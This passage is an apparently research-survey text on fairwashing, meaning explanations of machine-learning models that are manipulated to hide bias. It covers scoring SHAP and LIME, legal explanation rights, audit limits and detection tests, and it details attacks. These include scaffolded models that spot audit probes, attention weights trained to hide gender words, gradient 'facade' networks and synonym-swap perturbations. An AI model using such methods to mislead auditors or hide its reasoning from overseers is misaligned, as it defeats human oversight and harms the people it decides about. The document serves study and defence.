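2. For each feature, it sorts the records by value, divides them into 20 groups of roughly equal size, and averages the feature's scores within each group.
3. It joins these averages with straight lines and shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

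The predictor is then

$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

where $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The only fitted number is the level $\alpha_0$, which makes the average of $g$ equal the model's average output on the training records. The score on unseen records is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output on those records. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. A negative score means that a reader who used the explanation would do worse than one who knew only the average.

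The earlier loan model outputs 1 only for applicants with both a steady job and a clean record. Half of all applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have a clean record. SHAP gives the job a value of 3/8 or 1/8 for applicants who have one, and −3/8 or −1/8 for those who don't. The curve for the job averages these values, to 1/4 and −1/4 respectively, and the curve for the credit record is the same. Added to the model's average output of 1/4, the curves predict 3/4 for applicants with both, 1/4 for those with one, and −1/4 for those with neither. The true outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so every prediction is off by 1/4, and $R^2$ is 2/3. Swapping the two values on each curve lowers $R^2$ to −2.

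Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets of 270 to 8,192 records each, and 9 synthetic designs with controlled correlations and interactions between features. They trained a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model, a neural network and a support vector machine on each, and repeated the test on 20 random splits of the data. The table shows the average $R^2$ on the real datasets. For the second column, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. For the last column, they used regression to rescale each unshuffled curve.

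| Explanation method | Intact | Shuffled | Rescaled by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The score falls below zero when the explanations are shuffled, so it depends on their content. SHAP's lead over the other three methods is statistically significant, but the difference between ALE and partial dependence is not. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its slopes, which makes its curves too flat, and rescaling them removes most of its deficit. Flat curves also lower the score less when shuffled, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much information a method's explanations contain.

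One control suggests that explanations add less than these scores imply. Selbæk and Hammer built curves by averaging the model's predictions at each feature value, without using any explanations, and rescaled them by regression. This gave an $R^2$ of 0.781. SHAP's rescaled curves improved on that by only about 0.04, and LIME's did worse. Someone who has several hundred of the model's predictions can therefore rebuild most of what these explanations would reveal about its outputs.

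### Why SHAP's lead depends on correlated features

Selbæk and Hammer prove that, if the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best approximation to the model among all sums of one-feature curves. SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP scored higher on 12 of 13.

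Correlation between features can help SHAP. Suppose a model outputs the product $x_1x_2$, where each feature is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two features always match in real data. Real outputs are then 0 or 1. Partial dependence pairs each value of $x_1$ with every $x_2$ in the data and averages the outputs, which gives zero, so both curves are flat and $R^2$ is 0. SHAP also uses impossible combinations, but its scores plus the average output must equal the model's prediction for each real data point. Each feature gets a score of $(x_1^2-2/3)/2$, and adding both scores to the average output of 2/3 gives $x_1^2$, so $R^2$ is 1.

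If the two features are independent instead, both methods score 0, because the product is then a pure interaction, which no sum of separate curves can represent. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is poor or that the model isn't additive. Selbæk and Hammer suggest comparing the score with the share of the model that is additive, but their estimate of that share is an upper limit on the score only if the features are independent. On the real data, 48% of the scores for the other three methods exceeded it.

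They also warn against an easier way of scoring SHAP. To predict the output for a new person, one could take nearby people with known SHAP scores, add up each person's scores, and average the totals with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and favour the closest people. Because of local accuracy, this gives

$$\mathbb E[f]+\sum_i w_i\sum_j\phi_j(x_i)=\sum_i w_i f(x_i).$$

The individual attributions no longer appear, so the result is just an average of the model's outputs for nearby people. A provider could replace every explanation with invented numbers that have the right total and get the same result.

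### Six metrics and a damaged explanation

Selbæk and Hammer also compared their score with five established metrics, using explanations they had damaged by either adding noise half as large as each curve's variation or shuffling the curve. The table shows how often each metric ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one.

| Metric | Noise added | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.8% |
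| $R^2$ of the rebuilt model | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 28.3% |

Infidelity usually rated the shuffled explanation as better. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the metric being sensitive mainly to the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity rate explanations as better when the total score is concentrated on a few features. Noise tends to enlarge a few scores at random, so these metrics rated the damaged explanations as better in both tests.

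Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It did well because damaged curves are more jagged, but deliberately deceptive explanations may not be. For example, a provider that gave everyone the same invented scores would get a perfect result.

Overall, the $R^2$ score and faithfulness correlation did not differ significantly in detecting damage, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer $R^2$. The comparison may also favour $R^2$, because the researchers damaged the curves from which they calculate it. Damaging the original attributions instead might have changed the ranking.

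### What the score would show for an attacked model

Selbæk and Hammer did not test any manipulated models, and their paper is too recent for much follow-up work. The following argument is based on their construction, not on experiments.

Take a scaffolded model with ten features. For real people it outputs 1 if race is 1, and for probes it outputs the value of an irrelevant feature $u$. Race and $u$ are independent, and each is 1 for half the population. If every SHAP query except the complete record goes to the harmless model, the rebuilt predictor is

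$$g=\tfrac12+0.1\,(\text{race}-\tfrac12)+0.9\,(u-\tfrac12).$$

On real people, the false explanation's $R^2$ is −0.62, whereas true SHAP scores for the biased model would give 1. $R^2$ would therefore expose this attack, because it compares the explanation with decisions about real people, which the provider wants to keep biased. The test records must be real, however, because the same false explanation would score 0.98 on artificial records that the wrapper sends to the harmless model.

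A decoy correlated with race would weaken the test. If $u$ is a postcode that matches race for 90% of people, the false explanation scores about 0.62 on real people, even though it gives race almost no credit. That score is higher than LIME's average for unmanipulated models, so an auditor would have little reason to suspect manipulation.

The score would not detect the manipulation of Anders and colleagues' credit model. For real applicants, the huge contributions of income and tax cancel out, so $R^2$ is 1 both before and after the manipulation.

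The method also works less well for yes/no features, which include many of the sensitive ones. The curve for such a feature has only two points, so it is always a straight line and shows little about how explanation methods differ. Selbæk and Hammer excluded the German Credit data, a common test case for attacks, because most of its columns are yes/no features.

The score also can't assess a single explanation. In the experiments, each LIME curve combined explanations of 300 records, or about 15 for each of the 20 groups. One false explanation would therefore shift one point on a curve by about a fifteenth of that explanation's error. An attacker who falsifies explanations only for selected inputs could leave the score almost unchanged, and an applicant with only one explanation can't calculate the score.

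## Can an auditor or a reader detect a manipulated explanation?

An auditor or reader needs evidence about the model that the provider did not select in order to detect a false explanation. A refused applicant has one decision, its explanation, and whatever else the law requires the provider to disclose.

### What the law entitles a person to

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

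The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. They did not ask for the nearest counterfactual, so a weak one might qualify, even though it reveals little about a complex model.

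The Vienna court that referred the case had also asked whether CK must be able to verify what the agency told her, since otherwise any company could supply incorrect information. Its expert had proposed that the agency disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which that value stays the same. The agency would also list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have recalculated her own score and checked the rule against other people's results.

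The Court of Justice did not make such a check part of the right to an explanation. It pointed to a separate right to see the personal data behind the decision and check that they are correct, which lets a person verify the model's input but not the explanation. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Supervisory authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. The person who can check an explanation under EU law is therefore usually an official.

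Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services, the person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The article applies only where no other EU law already grants this right, so it probably matters most when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions does not apply.

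Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the amended Article 113 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), because it is not among the listed exceptions. But the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and their providers' duties, until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts many systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly.

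In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines under which a consumer first obtains an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach of the law, complains to a market surveillance authority. This process works well against a careless company, but a fairwashed explanation is designed to suggest no breach, so the consumer would have no reason to complain. Some consumers may also have no authority to complain to. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum reported in the summer that several member states had yet to appoint theirs.

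American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. The federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies even if a complex algorithm prevents the lender from identifying those reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the NCLC's entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the circular only interpreted a duty that comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation. The CFPB also told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) not to tick inaccurate reasons on a sample form. A lender that gives false reasons therefore breaks the rules, but the applicant gets only a short list of reasons and can't test them without access to the model.

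### Pooling explanations

Applicants could compare their decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask what an auditor, such as a regulator or a campaign group, could learn from the records of $n$ randomly drawn real people, with the model's decision and local explanation for each. The auditor can neither choose the inputs nor look inside the model. These data resemble the list of scores that the Viennese expert wanted, with explanations in place of the formula.

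They treat an explanation as a region $R_x$ around the applicant $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside it. An anchor fits this description directly, with a box as its region and a constant decision as its rule. They interpret gradients and LIME as linear rules that hold in some small region. The local loss of an explanation is the share of real people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

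$$L(E,f,x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\ \big|\ x'\in R_x\big].$$

Here $E$ is the explanation method, $f$ the model and $\mu$ the distribution of real people. The auditor sets a threshold $\gamma$ for an unacceptable local loss. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanations reach it:

$$L_\gamma(E,f)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[L(E,f,x)\ge\gamma\big].$$

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refuses everybody under 25 who earns less than £20,000. If 50 applicants fit that description and the bank approved 10 of them, the local loss is 0.2, which is unacceptable if the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.1. If 30% of all applicants received explanations with a local loss above the threshold, the explainability loss is 0.3. An average of the local losses would not distinguish a bank whose explanations are each wrong about a tenth of the people they cover from a bank that gives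 one applicant in ten a completely false explanation.

### Why the audit needs so many records

The auditor can test a rule only on people who fall within its region. Let $\lambda$, the locality, be the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss to within $\epsilon_2$, and accepts a relative blur of $\epsilon_1$ around the threshold $\gamma$. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, whatever procedure the auditor uses, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if

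$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}},\qquad \epsilon=\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2),$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The theorem requires small tolerances (below 1/48) and $\gamma$ below 1/3, but it holds for almost any distribution of data and even for explanations as simple as anchors. In the other direction, they give a procedure that succeeds with a number of records of the order of

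$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The table works out the second one for $\gamma=0.1$, $\epsilon_1=0.1$ and $\epsilon_2=0.05$, with the constants left out as well, so only the order of magnitude means anything.

| Share of people in the smallest region | Records needed to expect one person in it | Records that suffice for the audit |
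|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 1 in 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 12 trillion |

An auditor cannot always make up for sparse regions by combining weak evidence from many of them. For example, every explanation at one bank might be wrong for 10% of the people in its region, while at a second bank half the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong for 20%. With $\gamma=0.15$, the explainability loss is 0 at the first bank and 0.5 at the second. If no region contains more than one other person from the sample, the auditor sees the explanation fail for 10% of those people at either bank and cannot tell the banks apart.

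With two people in each region, the banks differ because the rule fails for both people in 1% of regions at the first bank and in 2% at the second. The proof of the lower bound constructs models that are harder to tell apart. These models look identical until the auditor has found a certain minimum number of people in a single region, and that number rises as the tolerances shrink.

The cases in the last two rows of the table are plausible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider data spread evenly over three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, where the model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Suppose a linear rule inside a ball explains the approval of an applicant on the outer sphere. A large ball includes people from several spheres, and no linear boundary separates them properly. For carefully chosen gaps between the spheres, either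 the rule is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is about 1 in 20,000 for 10 features and 1 in 1.2 billion for 20.

They expect image explanations to be just as local, because a heatmap that fits one photograph gives almost no information about the next. Anchors for tables with few features are the favourable case, because the search for them selects for wide coverage. SHAP falls outside the framework because it specifies no region or rule, and so implies nothing about other people that their decisions could contradict.

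The lower bound applies to estimates for the whole population in the worst case. Exposing one false statement can be much easier. If the bank says it refuses *everybody* under 25 who earns less than £20,000, a single approved applicant who fits that description disproves it. But this requires the provider to specify the exact region an explanation covers, and LIME and gradient explanations normally don't specify one.

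### What more access would achieve

If a provider had to state the region and the claimed accuracy of each explanation, as on the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, applicants would at least have a claim they could try to refute. The next step would be to let the auditor choose the inputs. About 400 random people from a region are enough to estimate the local loss to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however small the region is. But it is hard to find 400 realistic records in a region that contains hardly any real people. If the auditor invents them carelessly, a scaffolded model can detect that they are probes and switch to its harmless component.

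An auditor with access to the model can avoid the problem in simple cases. With a decision tree, the auditor can list every leaf that overlaps the region and check the rule against all of them, without querying anyone's record. Such an exhaustive check is generally not possible for large neural networks. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that such explanations are sound, and that only a third party with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data, could do so. They leave open what access would be enough.

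They also stress that a low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Bordt and colleagues, writing from a legal perspective, similarly conclude that a test can at best establish that an explanation is consistent with the decisions.

### Statistical tests for fairwashing

If a provider explains its model through a surrogate, mismatches between the surrogate and the model's decisions can reveal fraud. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi et al., 2022) proposes a test called FRAUD-Detect, which compares how the surrogate's mistakes are distributed in different groups.

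The model in the earlier example approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The surrogate that halved the gap by approving ten more women agrees with the model on every man but on only 90% of women, so comparing the agreement rates exposes the manipulation. A surrogate that is harder to detect refuses five men whom the model approved and approves five women whom the model refused. The gap again falls to 10 percentage points, but agreement is 95% in both groups. The mistakes now differ in direction, since every mistake about a man hurts him and every mistake about a woman helps her.

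No surrogate can avoid leaving a trace of this kind. In each group $k$, let $a_k$ be the share of people the surrogate wrongly approves and $r_k$ the share it wrongly refuses, taking the model's decision as correct. Its approval rate is then the model's plus $a_k-r_k$, so

$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}}=\text{gap}_{\text{model}}+(a_{\text{men}}-r_{\text{men}})-(a_{\text{women}}-r_{\text{women}}).$$

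A surrogate can narrow the gap only if its net mistakes differ between the groups. FRAUD-Detect summarises differences in the surrogate's fidelity across groups as a single divergence. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that this divergence was significantly larger for deliberately fairwashed surrogates than for honestly built ones, and report that the test still worked against an attacker who knew about it.

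Proving intent is the hard part. Even a surrogate built honestly is simpler than the model and makes mistakes, and its error rates can differ between men and women. The auditor must decide how much divergence is suspicious, and a provider that narrows the gap only slightly can stay below that level. The test also requires a surrogate that makes its own predictions, so the auditor can't apply it to a list of SHAP scores for one person.

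To run the test, the auditor needs the model's decisions and each person's group. The auditor can use the same data to calculate the model's own gap between groups, which is 20 points in this example. Because that gap already shows the unfairness, comparing the model with the surrogate is useful mainly as evidence that the provider misrepresented its model. Data on race or health are also legally sensitive. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act let providers and users of AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but, as FPF notes, the amendments do not require them to look for it.

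Another test asks whether people who match on everything relevant get the same explanation whatever their group. Popoola and Sheppard make this the definition of a fair explanation:

$$P\big(E(X)\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a\big)=P\big(E(X)\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b\big),$$

where $A$ is the protected attribute and $X_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant features. In their illustration, a lender approves two otherwise identical applicants from different groups, but the explanations show debt counting more heavily against one of them. The comparison can reveal such double standards if the explanations are honest. A provider that fabricates them can simply give both applicants the same scores and pass. Popoola and Sheppard themselves hold that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, partly because this depends on what would happen if someone's group were different, and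 observed data can't settle that without causal assumptions.

### Proving that the calculation was honest

*ExpProof*, a cryptographic protocol for LIME-style explanations, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it.

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the provider can't later pass off different weights as the committed ones.
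2. With each decision, the provider sends the explanation and a proof that the agreed method produces that explanation from the committed model and the applicant's record.
3. The applicant or an auditor checks the proof with public software, and confirms that other people's proofs refer to the same commitment.

Under the scheme, a provider can still show the auditor one model and use another for customers unless the decisions about customers also come with proofs. The random draws need the same protection as the weights, because a provider that controlled LIME's randomness could rerun it until it produced a mild explanation, and then truthfully prove that this run was correct.

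A scaffolded model passes as easily as a retrained one, because the provider can commit to the whole wrapper. In the earlier example, Ann would receive a valid proof that SHAP gives her race a score of 0.

A correctly computed explanation may still be uninformative, as a gradient is to a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable. A proof would be more useful if it established a property that makes the explanation informative, such as a limit on the model's curvature or the claim that an anchor holds throughout its region. These properties are harder to prove because they cover every input in a region instead of one run of an algorithm.

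### What human readers notice

Most readers can rely only on their own judgement to detect a manipulated explanation. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how easily explanations can persuade domain experts to trust a model. They used a model that relied on race and gender to make bail decisions, and constructed explanations that closely matched its decisions but named correlated features instead. Experts who saw these explanations were considerably more willing to trust the model than those whose explanations mentioned race and gender.

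The participants reasoned sensibly from what they saw. They objected to a model when its explanation showed that it used race, and they had no evidence that the other explanations omitted race. The experiment therefore measures how much a false explanation influences people, rather than how well they detect one when clues are available.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) provides indirect evidence. The study showed people predictions and heatmaps from image classifiers, some of which were defective, and asked whether they would recommend each model. Participants mostly failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps and relied on whether the predictions looked right. Checking the predictions is reasonable, but it would not reveal an attack that leaves them unchanged.

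*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised study in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with heatmaps that could have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant.

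Those unaltered heatmaps showed that a flawed model relied on irrelevant features, but the clinicians still largely followed its advice. A heatmap that an attacker has manipulated to look plausible should be even harder to notice, although this study did not test one.

Showing people the model itself may not help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, some of whom could see a simple model's internal workings. Those participants were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw only a black box, apparently because they had too much information to take in and so paid less attention to the prediction.

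### Has it happened outside research?

No court or regulator appears to have publicly found that a company used any of the published attacks to manipulate a LIME, SHAP or counterfactual explanation. In the published demonstrations, researchers used public datasets and models they had trained or altered themselves.

The Austrian credit case comes closest. The Vienna court saw clear indications that what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK was "contrary to the facts", because the score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, while the profile it sent the phone operator led the operator to refuse her. Neither court found that the agency meant to deceive her. The Court of Justice said the agency might not have given her the profile it prepared for the operator, and held that the agency had to explain any difference between the two results.

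CK noticed a problem because the information contradicted the decision. A competent manipulation leaves no such contradiction, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The absence may equally mean that companies rarely bother with such manipulation, since a provider that doesn't have to prove its explanation can write a vague or false one by hand, without retraining a model or building a wrapper.

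## Do explanations of language models have the same weaknesses?

The attacks and theorems described so far mostly concern tables and images. Text is different because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Attribution methods can still give each token a score, but the points between embeddings don't correspond to any text.

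Deleting a word to measure its importance can also produce text unlike anything the model was trained on, which is the text equivalent of an off-manifold input. One remedy uses the language model BERT to fill the gap with likely words and averages the classifier's outputs over them. *Double Trouble* (2021) illustrates the drawback with the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". BERT can predict "hot" and "air" from the other words, so both score near zero however much the classifier relies on them. The paper also argues that the remedy addresses a minor problem, since deleting a single word has little effect on a classifier's accuracy.

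### Attention weights that hide the important words

Many language models contain attention layers, which combine the tokens' representations $v_i$ into a weighted sum $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and researchers often read them as a ready-made explanation of what the model focuses on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep these weights low for a chosen set of words $\mathcal I$, such as "he" and "she", by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

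$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\alpha_i\Big).$$

The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ if the chosen words get half the attention and about $0.01\lambda$ if they get 1%. BERT has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, and each head has its own weights. Because an auditor might inspect the heads one by one, one version of the attack penalises whichever head gives the chosen words the most attention. The table shows the results of that version with $\lambda=0.1$. Attention in the table is the total weight on the chosen words.

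| Task and words to hide | Accuracy without those words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention | Manipulated: accuracy, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician; gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.1%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject; gender words | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Film review plus an unrelated sentence; the review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.7%, under 0.01% |
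| Admission from reference letters; rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7%, 28.9% | 76.7%, 0.6% |

The second and third tasks give the clearest evidence of deception, because no model could do so well without the hidden words. A smaller recurrent network, which processes text word by word, had more trouble with the film reviews, where its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

A word that receives little attention can still have a large influence, because the model can compensate by enlarging the word's representation. A weight of 0.001 on a vector of length 500 contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. Pruthi and colleagues observed this in a simple network that applies attention directly to the embeddings. Their recurrent network instead passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set its attention on gender words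 to exactly zero, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases.

The researchers also showed three graduate students 50 biographies, with words highlighted according to the attention weights. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and none when they saw the manipulated weights, although both models used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the original ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). The students agreed closely with each other, but three people are too few to estimate how often such highlights would deceive other readers.

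### A second network that supplies the gradient

A gradient depends on the whole network, so it might seem harder to fake than attention. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, first tried to train false gradients into the model itself, as others had done for images and tables, but this noticeably reduced accuracy. They then left the original model $f$ alone and added the output of a small second network $g$, which they called a facade:

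$$\tilde f(y\mid x)=f(y\mid x)+g(y\mid x).$$

They trained the facade to minimise

$$-\lambda_g\sum_{j\in A}a_j-\mathbb H\big(g(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $a_j$ is token $j$'s share of the gradient attribution and $A$ is the set of tokens that should look important. The entropy $\mathbb H$ is highest when $g$ gives every class the same score, in which case adding $g$ doesn't change the prediction. The facade is a practical counterpart of the wiggle in the proof by Günther and colleagues, since its output is nearly flat but its slope is steep.

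The combined model made the same predictions as the original BERT model in 99% of cases on sentiment analysis and 98% on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows how often the first word of the text ranked as most important, before and after the researchers added a facade that targeted it.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
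|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Inference | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

Integrated gradients resisted the attack because it gives the same scores to any two models with the same outputs on every input, and the combined model's outputs are close to the original's. But when Wang and colleagues first retrained the original model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the sentiment examples, though in only 5.6% of the inference examples.

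They also hid gender bias in the surgeon-or-physician classifier by combining it with a facade that they had trained, for sentiment analysis, to highlight common words such as "the". Gender pronouns received 15% more gradient attribution than the average token in the original model and 56% less in the combined model. Integrated gradients still gave them 54% more than average in the combined model.

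An attacker can interleave the two networks' weights so that they look like one larger BERT model, then shuffle the rows and columns to hide the merge. Wang and colleagues didn't test in depth how well this conceals the facade. They expected LIME, SHAP and anchors to be unaffected, since these methods use only the model's outputs. They left open whether a single model could fool every kind of explanation method.

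### Swapping words without changing the label

Someone who can't alter the model can alter the text. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, adapted the perturbation attacks on images to words. Their attack needs only the model's outputs and explanations:

1. The software masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the attribution changes.
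2. Starting with the top-ranked word, it looks up 15 candidate synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech.
3. From the candidates that leave the predicted label unchanged, it keeps the one that changes the attribution most, then moves to the next word. It stops once it has replaced a set share of the words, at most 40% in the experiments.

The experiments covered gradients, integrated gradients and attention on five datasets and six architectures, including BERT. In every combination, the attack reduced the correlation between the old and new attributions much more than substituting random synonyms did. No architecture was clearly more robust for the two gradient methods, but attention weights were more robust in transformers than in the recurrent network.

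In one film review, the attack replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The correlation between the integrated-gradients scores before and after was only 0.18, while the classifier's confidence stayed the same. In a news item about an air base in Romania, the correlation was −0.07, and the confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But one replacement changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", which changes who the story is about. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but that evidently doesn't guarantee that a reader would miss the change.

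The attacker doesn't need access to the target model. Texts prepared against one model and explanation method also disrupted explanations from other models and methods, though less than a direct attack did. A fixed list of word replacements, such as "decent" for "good" and "cinematographic" for "movie", reduced the correlation without any queries during the attack. As with images, though, a changed attribution may correctly describe how the model handles the changed text.

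### Attributions for large language models

Current work on explaining large language models uses the same families of methods. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) lists integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP and LIME, as well as attention, which it calls often unreliable. But these models generate text instead of choosing a class, and they usually pick each token partly at random.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guaranteed properties of Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, hold only if the same input always gives the same output, so randomness undermines them. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan 70% of the time, whether or not the prompt contains a certain sentence. If the explanation software queries the model once with the sentence and once without, there is a probability of $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$ that the two answers differ and the irrelevant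 sentence appears to matter.

Researchers also check attributions for language models with tests of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs both tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters, setting tokens to zero instead of deleting them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that such tests are valid only if the model saw masked text during training. It also criticizes gradients because they describe the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, while a reader wants to know what happens if a word is removed.

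These tests have two further problems when applied to text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deleting the right sentence from a biography often has a limited effect, because the model can write something plausible from memory. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can score well because the test leaves more of the text in place when it uses that method's scores. The paper therefore compares methods at the same probability of keeping a token.

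There is some evidence on stability, mostly from random changes:

- *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings and rewrites active sentences as passive ones. Its own method gave the most stable scores of those it compared.
- *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten slightly altered copies of DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, and ranked tokens by attention. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% swapped places in more than 10% of cases. "Not" and "bad" swapped in 40%.
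- *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) identifies which of a user's messages led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered the F1 score for finding the right ones from 61.9 to 46.9, on a scale of 0 to 100.

The last result is the most worrying of the three, because users rephrase things all the time and nobody chose these paraphrases to do damage. A deliberate search for harmful paraphrases would presumably find ones that do more damage.

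Nobody appears to have published such a search, or any other attack like those of Pruthi, Wang and Ivankay, against attributions for a current large language model. They tested their attacks on much smaller models. The amount of computation required may be one reason. For an average news item of 45 words, the word-swapping attack computes 45 explanations just to rank the words, and up to 15 more for each word it tries to replace. If each explanation requires many queries to a large model, the total computation becomes large. The facade doesn't need this computation for each text, and its construction isn't specific to BERT, so the lack of a test isn't evidence that large models are safe from it.

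### Explanations that the model writes itself

Most chatbot users never see an attribution. They ask the model why it gave an answer, and it writes a reason. A reason written after the answer is also a post-hoc explanation, but a second prompt produces it instead of LIME or SHAP. Step-by-step reasoning comes before the answer and may influence it, but researchers usually test both kinds of explanation together.

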